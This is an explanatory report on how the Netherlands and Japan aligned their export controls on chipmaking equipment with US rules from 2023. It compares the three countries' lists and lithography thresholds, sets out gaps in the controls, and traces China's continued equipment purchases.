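# Dutch and Japanese alignment with US chipmaking equipment controls on China since 2023

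## Why the United States needed the two countries, and what was agreed in January 2023

In January 2023 the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding to restrict China's access to advanced chipmaking equipment, the machines that turn silicon wafers into chips. The three governments have not published its terms. The understanding was meant to bring Dutch and Japanese firms under limits like those the United States had placed on its own firms on 7 October 2022. Later in 2023 both countries introduced new licence requirements, which let firms export an item only with their government's permission. A licence requirement comes close to a ban when officials apply a "presumption of denial", a policy of refusing applications unless there is a strong reason to grant them.

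### Chipmaking machines and who makes them

A chip factory builds circuits on a wafer layer by layer. Deposition machines coat the wafer with extremely thin films. Lithography machines print a pattern onto it by shining light through a photomask, a transparent plate that carries the circuit design. Etching machines engrave the printed pattern into the wafer, cleaning machines remove the leftover light-sensitive coating, and polishing machines flatten the surface dozens of times along the way. Other machines inspect the result.

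TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks ASML of the Netherlands first among the five leading firms, ahead of Tokyo Electron of Japan and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The countries' strengths differ by type of machine. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated that US firms had 61 percent of world sales of deposition machines in 2024, 60 percent of polishing machines and 59 percent of dry etching machines. Japanese firms had 15 percent of deposition and 29 percent of dry etching. In lithography, the Netherlands had 79 percent and Japan 17 percent. These figures postdate the January 2023 understanding, but changes in share since 2019 had not altered who led.

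Lithography largely determines how small a circuit can be. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, which Gregory Allen and Emily Benson wrote in March 2023 for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ranks the relevant kinds from most to least advanced:

1. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which only ASML makes.
2. Argon fluoride immersion, or immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet). The machine passes light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres through water, which sharpens the image. It entered commercial use in the mid-2000s.
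3. Argon fluoride dry, which uses the same light without the water and dates from the late 1990s.
4. Krypton fluoride, an older form of deep ultraviolet from the late 1980s.
5. I-line, already widespread by the mid-1980s.

The ranking is not absolute, because a factory can print finer features than a single exposure allows by exposing one layer several times and shifting the pattern between exposures, a technique called multiple patterning. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis argued that this technique lets immersion machines, dry argon fluoride machines and even some krypton fluoride machines print features below 45 nanometres. Allen and Benson accepted this in theory but doubted that a factory relying only on old machines could make advanced chips in competitive quantity and at a competitive price. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the one before.

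### The US equipment rules of October 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the American policy in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which set a threshold for each of the main types of chip. Logic chips, which do the computing, were restricted if they used non-planar transistors or a manufacturing process of 16/14 nanometres or less. The threshold for DRAM, a computer's short-term memory, was 18 nanometres or less, and for NAND, its long-term storage, 128 layers or more.

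To keep Chinese factories from making such chips, the bureau combined a list control with an end-use control. The list control requires a licence based on the type of machine. It named 11 types, all for deposition and none for lithography. One entry covers machines that deposit cobalt by electroplating. Another covers machines that can fill a hole with tungsten or cobalt without leaving a gap, where the hole is less than 40 nanometres wide and more than five times as deep as it is wide.

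The end-use control required a licence based on what the buyer would do with an item. It covered anything under US jurisdiction, including an ordinary etching machine or a spare part, if the exporter knew it would go to a factory in China making chips beyond the thresholds. It also covered items for building chipmaking equipment in China. CSIS illustrated the combined effect with SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. SMIC's 14-nanometre plants faced a presumption of denial for all American equipment, while its 28-nanometre plants could still buy everything except the 11 listed types. Factories in China owned by American firms or by firms from certain partner countries got case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial.

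These rules largely did not restrict Dutch and Japanese machines. The US foreign direct product rule controls some goods that firms abroad make with US technology. But Swanson (2023), in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S.*, reported for the New York Times that the October version covered chips and not the machines for making them. Later US rules extended it to the machines. The October rules did bar Americans from servicing foreign machines at advanced Chinese factories without a licence, but to restrict sales of the machines themselves, Washington needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to cooperate.

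### The argument for alignment

The United States argued that its controls could hurt Chinese chipmaking for a time, because US firms led in some machines, but would lose their force if it acted alone. Dutch and Japanese firms controlled lithography. They could also start making the machines in which US firms led and sell them to the customers those firms had lost, a practice known as backfilling.

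The claim about the American lead holds best for the 11 listed types. Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce in charge of the rules, said these machines were "US-only made" and had no foreign competition in a public interview at the Washington think tank CNAS, *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). The lead was only partial for the ordinary machines under the end-use control. Japanese firms already sold more than a quarter of the world's dry etching machines, so a Chinese plant that lost its American supplier might have found an existing substitute.

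For the listed machines, backfilling was forecast but had not yet happened. According to CSIS, Dutch and Japanese firms had stayed out because competing with an entrenched American supplier would have cost a firm billions or tens of billions of dollars in research for a small and unprofitable share of the market. The October rules offered such a firm the large Chinese market with no American rival in it. Once established there, it could challenge US firms elsewhere. Allen and Benson estimated that China by itself would probably need decades to replace the American machines, but that Dutch or Japanese help could have it "back up and running in as little as a year or two".

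Allen and Benson show no calculation for their estimate of a year or two, and it is hard to reconcile with their own description of the machines as among the most complicated in the world economy. Estevez, who had reason to stress the danger, said only that ASML or Tokyo Electron could develop the machines "over time". The estimate is better read as the fast end of the range. But the argument does not depend on it, because a delay of five years would still have left the United States with lost sales, stronger foreign competitors and little lasting effect on China. American equipment makers had a commercial interest in pressing this point. Benson told Swanson that the Dutch and Japanese also feared that foreign competitors would take their place if they left the Chinese market.

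The evidence on lithography is much stronger. In 2019, Dutch and Japanese firms together had more than 99 percent of the world market for steppers and scanners, the machines that expose wafers. China's leading producer, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, had a dry argon fluoride machine only at the prototype stage, and CSIS estimated that it was more than fifteen years behind. But the lithography premise supports a larger request than the backfilling premise does, because a Dutch or Japanese firm that stops selling advanced lithography machines gives up an existing business rather than sales it has never made. US firms had no comparable lithography sales to give up.

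After the October rules, a US official told Reuters that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", a remark that Allen and Isaac Goldston quote in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025). The main objection came from ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, who predicted two days before the Washington talks ended that China would develop the technology itself if it could not import it: "That will take time, but ultimately they will get there." His objection limits what joint controls could achieve, but it does not weaken the case against acting alone. Estevez conceded much of it when he said that he would not discount Chinese ingenuity and that the United States had restricted components for chipmaking machines to slow China down.

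The United States imposed its October 2022 controls without its allies, even though it needed their cooperation. CSIS says it did so because Chinese firms were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of controls, and because Washington wanted to show that it would bear costs before asking others to. Estevez likewise called the October rules a "down payment". The Diplomat (2023) gives a less flattering account, in which the United States had tried for months to persuade its allies and failed. The two accounts are compatible. Estevez said that the three governments had been talking before October, and three weeks after the rules came out he was still promising a deal "in the near term".

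### Why the existing forum could not do it

All three countries already belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree to require export licences for a common list of civilian goods with military uses. For lithography, the list covers machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or whose smallest printable feature, calculated by a formula, is 45 nanometres or less. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, and the formula does not account for multiple patterning, so in practice the list covered EUV machines but did not cover immersion DUV machines.

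Changing the list requires the consent of every member, including Russia, which made clear after its invasion of Ukraine and the export controls that followed that it would veto any change. Even without Russia, the process is slow. CSIS found in 2025 that a new entry can take up to three years. The founding document also rules out measures "directed against any state or group of states", which is hard to reconcile with a policy aimed at China.

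Wassenaar leaves each member free to decide whether to license a listed item. The Netherlands used that freedom in 2018, when it gave ASML a licence to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, which the press identified as SMIC. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020) describes how the United States then campaigned to stop the sale. US officials first looked for a way to block it themselves. Under the de minimis rule at the time, the United States could require a licence for many high-technology goods made abroad if American components made up more than 25 percent of their value. The Commerce Department audited the $150 million machine and, according to one source, found that its American components fell short of that share.

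The United States was left with trying to persuade the Dutch government. US and Dutch officials held at least four rounds of talks, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and during Rutte's visit to the White House on 18 July 2019 American officials gave him an intelligence report on what China could do with the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not issue another. Alper and colleagues concluded that the pressure "appears to have worked", but the Dutch foreign ministry said only that licensing was a matter of sovereign discretion. In January 2020 the US ambassador publicly confirmed that Washington wanted to discourage exports of chip technology to China (DutchNews.nl, *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China*, 2020).

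The Netherlands has withheld EUV licences for China ever since. It needed no new rule to do so, because EUV was already on the Wassenaar list. Immersion DUV was not on the list, and ASML kept shipping it to China.

### The talks in Washington

President Joe Biden raised the matter with Rutte and Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, in separate meetings in January 2023. Dutch and Japanese officials then came to Washington for talks led by Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, which ended on 27 January. The White House said the agenda was emerging technologies, aid to Ukraine and other issues, and declined to say whether there was an agreement on chips (Durbin and Madhani, 2023, *Biden’s huge computer chips campaign against China*).

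Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) broke the news the same day, citing people familiar with the matter. They said the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China "at least some" immersion machines, and Japan would set similar limits on Nikon, its main maker of such machines. Neither government planned an announcement, and the legal work could take months. ASML said that weekend that it knew no details.

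Fear of Chinese retaliation best explains the silence. Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), a law firm's briefing, attributes that explanation to a person familiar with the talks. It adds that for similar reasons each country would draft its own measures instead of copying the American ones, and that Japan's would not name China. Rutte told reporters that his government would communicate about the subject "only in a very limited way" because it was so sensitive. Beijing had meanwhile urged "the relevant countries" to protect their own long-term interests.

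Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal", since the parties had yet to settle some of the details. The word also suited governments that preferred to present their later rules as national decisions. But on 31 January Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, told reporters, "We can't talk about the deal right now". Alper and Shepardson (2023), in *U.S. official acknowledges Japan, Netherlands deal to curb chipmaking exports to China*, called this the most direct acknowledgement of the deal by an American official up to then. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, described the outcome more cautiously, as a symbolic win whose scope further negotiations would determine.

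Officials confirmed little more on the record than that an arrangement existed. Unnamed sources with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that it included limits on exports of advanced lithography equipment to China and a commitment to prevent backfilling of American machines.

The rest of Allen and Benson's account was inference of varying strength. They inferred that the lithography restrictions would extend to immersion DUV machines. The Dutch were already withholding EUV, so an agreement that added anything for them had to cover less advanced machines. A US government commission on artificial intelligence had also recommended in 2021 that the three countries restrict EUV and immersion DUV machines, to constrain Chinese production at 16 nanometres and below. This inference is the best supported because Bloomberg's sources also said the Dutch would restrict "at least some" immersion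 machines, though that wording left open which ones. Allen and Benson thought it likely that the understanding covered components for lithography machines. They considered a limit on consulting services more speculative, and said only that a wider range of equipment, materials and chemicals "may" have been included.

They expected the Dutch government to rely on Article 4 of the European Union's export control regulation, which concerns weapons of mass destruction, but the rule published in June 2023 cited Article 9, on public security. Mayer Brown had pointed to Article 9 in February. CSIS noted that the Netherlands might never disclose some changes, such as a shift from judging certain licence applications case by case to presuming that it would refuse them.

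## What the Japanese and Dutch rules of 2023 cover

In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands each expanded the list of chipmaking machines that firms need a licence to export. Neither country banned sales of this equipment to China, and neither named China in its rules. The American rules of October 2022 had named China and set a presumption of denial for licences to supply its advanced factories. Japan and the Netherlands published no such presumption, so their rules don't indicate how readily officials would grant licences.

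Japan's licence requirement applies to every destination. The Dutch one applies to every destination outside the European Union (Baker McKenzie, 2023), so ASML can send a listed machine to Germany without a licence but needs one for Taiwan, the United States or China. The Government of the Netherlands called the measure "country-neutral" in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), which announced the order. Neutral wording suited both governments, which were worried about Chinese retaliation, but it also put sales to friendly countries under the licence requirement.

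### Japan's 23 items

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published draft rules on 31 March 2023 and took public comments until 29 April. It issued the final rules on 23 May, and they took effect on 23 July. METI's official summary, *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), gives the legal basis as the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Article 48 requires the minister's permission to export certain goods, and Article 25 requires it for certain technology. A cabinet order names the broad categories of goods, and a ministerial ordinance sets the technical specifications. Chipmaking equipment was already one of the categories, so METI only had to amend its own ordinance. Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang (2023), in *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, count 33 controlled types of chipmaking equipment,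 up from 10.

The 23 additions cover most steps in chipmaking. The descriptions below follow CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a Japanese export control association's summary of the draft.

| Process | Items | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Removing impurities in a vacuum; removing surface impurities before another step; removing impurities after altering the wafer's surface |
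| Deposition | 11 | Cobalt plating and related metal processes; four further processes for tungsten, molybdenum or ruthenium; atomic-scale deposition on a rotating wafer; two processes for insulating layers; crystalline silicon and its compounds; etch-resistant films; coatings for EUV masks |
| Annealing (heat treatment) | 1 | Removing gaps inside thin films |
| Lithography | 4 | Immersion DUV machines; EUV pellicles; machines that make EUV pellicles; machines that coat and develop wafers for EUV |
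| Etching | 3 | Dry etching for the most advanced three-dimensional structures; wet etching; narrow, deep etching |
| Inspection | 1 | Inspecting EUV masks |

The wet etching entry covers machines that remove silicon germanium at least 100 times as fast as they remove silicon. Factories need this selectivity to make gate-all-around transistors, the successors to the finned transistors of the 16/14-nanometre generation. Factories grow alternate layers of silicon and silicon germanium, then dissolve the silicon germanium from the side. This leaves thin ribbons of silicon, and the gate that switches the current is wrapped around them. At a ratio of 100 to 1, a machine that removes 20 nanometres of silicon germanium takes at most 0.2 nanometres off the silicon, about the width of an atom.

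The entry for narrow, deep etching matters most for memory chips. Subject to some further conditions, it covers machines that etch insulating material to a depth more than 30 times the width, where the width is under 100 nanometres. A hole 80 nanometres wide, for example, would have to be more than 2.4 micrometres deep to meet this ratio. Makers of NAND storage etch such holes through a tall stack of memory layers.

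Five of the 23 items concern EUV. One is the pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps dust off the photomask. Because the Netherlands had never let an EUV machine go to China, these five entries did not affect existing Chinese production. They would matter if China built its own EUV machine and needed the equipment around it.

The ordinance also covers software for using the new items and the technology for designing or making them.

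### How Japan treats different destinations

Japan's licensing procedure depends on the destination. An exporter normally needs a separate licence for each shipment, but METI also grants bulk licences that cover many shipments. For the new items, exporters can use the easier kinds of bulk licence for 42 countries and territories. According to CISTEC, Japan started with the 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, removed Russia and itself, and added Taiwan and Singapore. About 160 other countries, including China, do not qualify for these easier licences.

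Accounts of Japan's licensing procedure for China differ slightly. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported that exports to China would need individual permission. Nakagawa and colleagues describe a possible exception, a bulk licence for repeated sales to the same established customer. CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023) also mentions this licence but says it "remains to be seen" how far METI would use it for China. The exception could matter a good deal because Chinese chipmakers are long-standing customers of Japanese equipment firms.

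Japan controls the know-how to design or build the listed machines more tightly than the machines themselves. Exporters of that know-how can get only the customer-specific bulk licence, even when the recipient is in the United States.

Trade minister Yasutoshi Nishimura told reporters that Japan's move was not coordinated with the American restrictions and that exports would continue where there was no military use, according to the BBC's *US-China chip war*. In CISTEC's account of his press conference, Nishimura acknowledged that he and other officials had exchanged views with the United States and the Netherlands, but insisted that Japan was adopting what it considered necessary and not aligning itself with the October rules. He also said that the measure was not an embargo.

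The denial is hard to accept as an account of how the rules came about, because the three governments had reached their understanding two months earlier, and METI itself listed recent export control developments in "the countries concerned" among its reasons for acting. It is a fairer description of the rules' content, since Japan's list differed from the American one and went further in several respects.

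### The Dutch order

Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, announced the measure in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023. The government published the order on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September. Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), the official text in the government gazette, forbids the export of six kinds of goods without a licence from the minister:

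- EUV pellicles.
- Machines that make EUV pellicles.
- Lithography machines that use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or that use a wavelength of 193 nanometres or longer and pass two tests, one of resolution and one of alignment.
- Atomic layer deposition machines for "work function" metals, which set the voltage at which a transistor switches on. The machine must be able to deposit titanium aluminium carbide, among other conditions.
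- Epitaxy machines, which grow crystalline layers of silicon or silicon germanium. The entry covers machines that work at 685°C or less, clean the wafer in a chamber of their own and keep it in a vacuum or inert gas between steps.
- Plasma deposition machines that fill gaps less than 25 nanometres wide between metal wires with an insulator, without leaving holes. The insulator must have a dielectric constant below 3.3, which reduces the power lost between neighbouring wires.

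The order also covers related software and technology, and specially designed parts and accessories. Allen and Benson thought in March that the January understanding probably included components for lithography machines, and the Dutch text confirms this.

Van Gerven reported in *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* that the Dutch order affected ASM International, which makes deposition machines, as well as ASML.

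The Dutch order cites Article 4 of a Dutch decree on strategic goods, which in turn uses the power in Article 9 of EU Regulation 2021/821, the European export control regulation. Article 9 lets a member state require licences for goods that are not on the common EU list, on grounds of public security or human rights. A government can use it to control a type of machine in advance, whoever buys it. CSIS had expected the Dutch to use Article 4 of the EU regulation instead, under which controls depend on what officials or the exporter know about a particular use.

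The Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it would notify the European Commission and the other member states, which could then adopt the requirement themselves. The government doubted that many would do so soon, because few countries have such equipment.

### The lithography threshold in numbers

Because the Wassenaar list left out immersion DUV machines, the Dutch and Japanese governments both needed a test that would catch them. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) applies its 45-nanometre limit to the result of this formula:

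Resolution = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens focuses on the wafer. K stands for the rest of the printing process, including the illumination and the light-sensitive coating, and a lower K means finer features. Wassenaar sets K at 0.35. The most capable immersion machines have a numerical aperture of 1.35, which gives:

0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres

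Fifty is above the limit of 45, so the rule does not cover these machines. A machine using the same light would need a numerical aperture of about 1.5 to fall within the limit, which is higher than a lens working through water can reach. The EU's own list uses the same formula with the same K (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), so the Dutch government could not rely on that list either.

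Japan and the Netherlands kept the 45-nanometre limit and lowered K to 0.25, which is the physical limit for a single exposure:

0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nanometres

The new K brings in immersion machines and still leaves out dry ones, with the limit falling almost exactly between the two. Without water, the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, so a dry machine using 193-nanometre light cannot score below 48.

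Japan's entry covers every immersion machine with a numerical aperture above about 1.07. The Dutch entry covers only those that also have a "dedicated chuck overlay" of 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay is the error in placing a new pattern on top of one that the same machine has already printed.

Overlay matters because of multiple patterning. Suppose a factory wants lines 20 nanometres apart and prints every second line in a second exposure. If the second exposure lands 1.5 nanometres to one side, the gaps between lines alternate between 18.5 and 21.5 nanometres. With an error of 2.4 nanometres, they alternate between 17.6 and 22.4. Larger errors spoil more chips, and errors add up when a layer needs three or four exposures.

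ASML confirmed that the order covered its NXT:2000i and later models, van Gerven reported. The older NXT:1980i uses the same light and has the same numerical aperture, so it also passes the resolution test, and only the overlay test can have excluded it. ASML said that a Dutch update of September 2024 added the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, according to *Dutch match US export curbs on semiconductor machines*, an AFP report in GPS Daily.

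The overlay test is a reasonable measure of how well a machine suits multiple patterning, but the 1.50-nanometre cut-off is not a physical limit. A machine just above it can still do multiple patterning, with more waste. The threshold covered only ASML's newest immersion models, which fits Schreinemacher's statement that the government had drafted the order "as precisely as possible" to avoid needless disruption to chip production.

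### How the lists compare with the American one

The American list changed soon after the Dutch order took effect. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) replaced the 11 deposition entries of October 2022 with a much longer list. The table compares only the list controls.

| | United States, October 2022 | Japan, July 2023 | Netherlands, September 2023 | United States, November 2023 |
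|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 types | 11 types | 3 types | Most of the original types and many more |
| Immersion DUV | None | All with a numerical aperture above about 1.07 | Overlay of 1.50 nm or less | Overlay of 2.4 nm or less |
| EUV pellicles and machines to make them | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Etching, cleaning and annealing | None | 7 types | None | Yes |
| EUV mask inspection | None | Yes | None | Yes |
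| Destinations | China | All | All outside the EU | Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, including China |

Japan's rules list 11 deposition items, the same number as the American rules of October 2022, but the two lists differ. CISTEC calculated that a single Japanese entry, the one that begins with cobalt plating, covered at least about 95 percent of the American list. On paper, that entry alone closed off nearly all the backfilling that Washington had feared from Japanese firms. The American list did not contain the other ten Japanese items.

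The Dutch order matches much less of the October 2022 list. Its entry for work function metals corresponds to one of the 11 American types, and its other entries go beyond them. According to the order's explanatory note, very few firms in the Netherlands make such equipment. A Dutch entry for cobalt plating would have guarded against a future Dutch competitor taking over sales that American firms had lost, but would have controlled little existing trade.

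The United States also aligned its controls with Japan's. For about four months, Japan had list controls on etching, cleaning and annealing machines that the United States did not. American firms already needed licences under the end-use control to supply such machines to China's advanced factories, but not to older ones. The US list of November then added similar machines, including wet etchers with the same selectivity of 100 to 1 as in Japan's list. The bureau also dropped one of its original 11 types of machine after an industry comment that factories had long used such machines to make older chips.

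The item numbers suggest that officials were working from common drafts, though they don't show who wrote what first. Bird & Bird's *Dutch national additional export control measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) notes that the codes in the Dutch order do not exist in the EU list. Yet the order lists epitaxy machines under 3B001.a.4, EUV pellicles under 3B001.l and pellicle-making machines under 3B001.m, and the American rule used the same three codes four months later. The Dutch order puts machines for work function metals under 3B001.d.12. The American rule lists them under d.8, but the bureau's reply to a public comment gives their new place as d.12, which looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

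Entries that cover the same equipment do not always set the same thresholds. The American, Dutch and Japanese lists all include machines that fill gaps with insulators. But the Dutch entry applies when a gap is at least as deep as it is wide, while the Japanese draft, in the translation by Nakagawa and colleagues, requires a depth of more than 50 nanometres. A machine designed only for gaps 20 nanometres wide and 30 deep would need a licence in the Netherlands but not in Japan.

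The mismatch is larger for immersion lithography. In November 2023 the United States added machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.4 nanometres to its controls. It claimed control over such machines made abroad that contained any controlled American content and were going to an advanced factory in China, unless the exporting country had an equivalent control. Japan's entry already covered these machines because it has no overlay limit, but the Dutch order did not cover them.

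The biggest difference from the US rules is that neither country's new rule copied the American end-use control, which also covers unlisted machines and spare parts. CSIS identified further gaps in Japan's controls. Japanese law does not control the re-export of a machine from a second country to a third. METI can ask an exporter to report such a move, but it cannot punish a firm that fails to do so. Japanese law also does not restrict Japanese engineers who live abroad and work for Chinese chipmakers, whereas the United States required licences for Americans who supported advanced chip production in China.

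### The first Dutch licences

The Dutch government forecast 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year after that. Each application had to name the destination, the recipient and the end user. The minister could attach conditions to a licence, and could later withdraw it for reasons of foreign or security policy.

The Dutch government did not immediately refuse licences for China, although observers expected it to. When the order took effect, ASML announced that it had licences to keep shipping the NXT:2000i and later models to Chinese customers until the end of 2023, but was unlikely to receive such licences from January 2024. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, had already reported that ASML expected no effect on its 2023 revenue forecast. On 1 January 2024, ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked a licence for two of the newest models, the NXT:2050i and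 NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of customers in China.

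## What the rules left open, and what China went on buying

The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 covered little beyond the machines on their lists. Chinese chipmakers could still buy unlisted machines from ASML and Tokyo Electron, even for advanced factories that American firms could supply only with a licence, and they bought many. The five leading equipment makers took in $38 billion from China in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

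### Four kinds of control

CSIS's March 2025 study by Allen and Goldston compares countries by four kinds of control. Two are the list controls and end-use controls that the United States combined in October 2022. The other two are:

- An end-user control, which depends on who receives an item. The main American example is the Entity List, a register of organisations and people that US officials consider a threat to national security or foreign policy.
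- A services control, which depends on the work someone does, such as repairing a machine, even if the machine itself needs no licence.

The United States uses all four against advanced Chinese chipmaking. The Netherlands and Japan had publicly used only list controls.

| | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| List control | Yes, including items outside the Wassenaar list | Yes, including items outside the Wassenaar list |
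| End-use control | Only for weapons of mass destruction, certain military uses and cyber surveillance | Only for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses |
| End-user control | None, except through EU sanctions | Only for organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses |
| Services control | Only for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses | Only for weapons of mass destruction |

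These limits matter most for unlisted goods. When a Dutch firm applies to export a listed machine, officials can consider the buyer and the intended use, and refuse a sale to SMIC that they would allow to a maker of car chips. Firms do not have to apply to export unlisted machines, so officials do not review those sales.

The House Select Committee on the CCP says that the Netherlands and Japan also restrict some ASML and Tokyo Electron machines by end user, but CSIS found no public controls of that kind on Chinese chip firms. Both could be true if the governments set the limits privately or through individual licences.

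Kevin Wolf, a former US assistant secretary of commerce, described most of these gaps to a Senate committee in February 2023, before either ally had published a rule. He expected no limits on Dutch and Japanese citizens who help advanced Chinese factories, and no equivalent of the Entity List. He also expected no specific controls on supplies for China's own equipment makers, so Dutch and Japanese firms could sell them parts that American firms could not.

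The allies also have no equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule, so their controls apply only to exports from their own territory. In 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals going to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites.

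### Why the two allies went no further

CSIS argues that effective controls need enforcement capacity and political will as well as legal powers. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their 2023 rules under laws they already had, so a lack of powers cannot fully explain why they waited. Allied officials told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they used existing laws to impose restrictions they had thought would need new legislation.

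The United States could restrict Americans' work at Chinese chip factories because it decided in 2022 that such work might support weapons of mass destruction. The allies could read their own rules the same way to control services, but they have not. The case that existing rules are enough is weaker for controls on goods made abroad, where CSIS accepts that allies may need new legislation.

On capacity, CSIS notes that the United States gave its export control bureau $222.4 million in 2024, almost twice what Germany planned for its office in 2025. The study gives no such figure for the Netherlands or Japan, so its argument about capacity is less well supported than its argument about will.

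Chinese pressure gave both governments a reason to hold back. Tan Jian, China's ambassador to the Netherlands, said of Dutch alignment with Washington that "China won't just swallow this". On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its order, China announced licence requirements for exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in chips and optical equipment. The requirements took effect on 1 August and, like the Dutch and Japanese rules, named no country. China dominated world production of both metals, and the measure showed that China could also restrict supplies the chip industry needed.

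In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that China had warned Japan of retaliation over possible new chip controls. When Japan proposed more controls the following January, China's commerce ministry said it reserved the right to take "necessary measures". China's threats did not prevent further controls by either the Netherlands or Japan.

### One order under three sets of rules

Suppose that in December 2023 a Chinese factory making 7-nanometre logic chips orders an NXT:1980i from ASML and a deposition machine that falls just below the control list's thresholds. It also requests repairs to an immersion machine it already owns.

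| Order | US rules | Dutch rules | Japanese rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:1980i | Licence needed, even for shipment from the Netherlands | No licence needed | Do not apply to a Dutch machine, but a comparable Nikon machine would need a licence |
| Unlisted deposition machine | Licence needed if an American firm supplies it | No licence needed if a Dutch firm supplies it | No licence needed if a Japanese firm supplies it |
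| Repairs | Licence needed for an American firm's parts and labour | Licence needed for specially designed parts if the machine is a listed model, but not for labour alone | No licence needed for labour alone |

ASML would need a US licence for the NXT:1980i under the November 2023 US rule on foreign machines with American content. But if the buyer made only 28-nanometre chips, ASML would need no licence from the American, Dutch or Japanese government. The House committee suspects that Chinese firms may be diverting some of these machines to advanced production.

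The deposition machine is an example of backfilling. An American supplier would face a presumption of denial when it applied for an export license, while a Dutch or Japanese competitor could ship a similar machine without applying to its own government. The United States could intervene only if the foreign machine contained enough American content to fall under US jurisdiction.

A factory that bought immersion machines before the rules took effect still depends on the manufacturer for the parts and maintenance that keep them working. The Dutch rules let ASML's engineers continue much of that work.

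### What China bought

Chinese firms had nearly four months' notice of Japan's rules and nearly six months' notice of the Dutch order. A Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data, cited by CSIS, found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. CSIS calls this stockpiling, and the timing supports that. However, customs data don't distinguish early purchases from orders for new factories.

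ASML's sales to China kept growing after the Dutch order. The figures below come from the House committee, except the forecast for 2026, which Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

| Period | China's share of ASML's sales | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 29% | Number of lithography machines |
| 2023 | 44% | Number of lithography machines |
| 2024 | 59% | Number of lithography machines |
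| 2024 | 36% | Revenue |
| First quarter of 2025 | 24% | Revenue |
| 2026 | About 20% | Revenue, company forecast |

The two figures for 2024 differ because China cannot buy EUV machines, which are ASML's most expensive. It buys many cheaper ones instead.

The Dutch order stopped sales of ASML's newest immersion machines to China, and Chinese buyers turned to the model just below the threshold. Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which the order covered, fell to zero between 2023 and 2024. Orders for the NXT:1980i, which it did not cover at first, nearly tripled. China's share of ASML's immersion machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

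Japan's trade was similar. CSIS reports that about half of Japan's chipmaking equipment sales went to China in the first three quarters of 2024. China accounted for as much as 44 percent of Tokyo Electron's revenue that year, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

The House Select Committee on the CCP also used data from the five equipment makers to compare their sales to Chinese companies that the United States had already placed on one of three restricted lists. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American firms' combined sales to these companies fell by 56 percent, to $786 million, while ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled theirs, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. The committee did not allege that any of these sales were illegal.

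These figures fit the American complaint about backfilling, but ASML's total is poor evidence for it because no American firm makes competing lithography machines. Tokyo Electron's figures are a better test because the company competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam Research.

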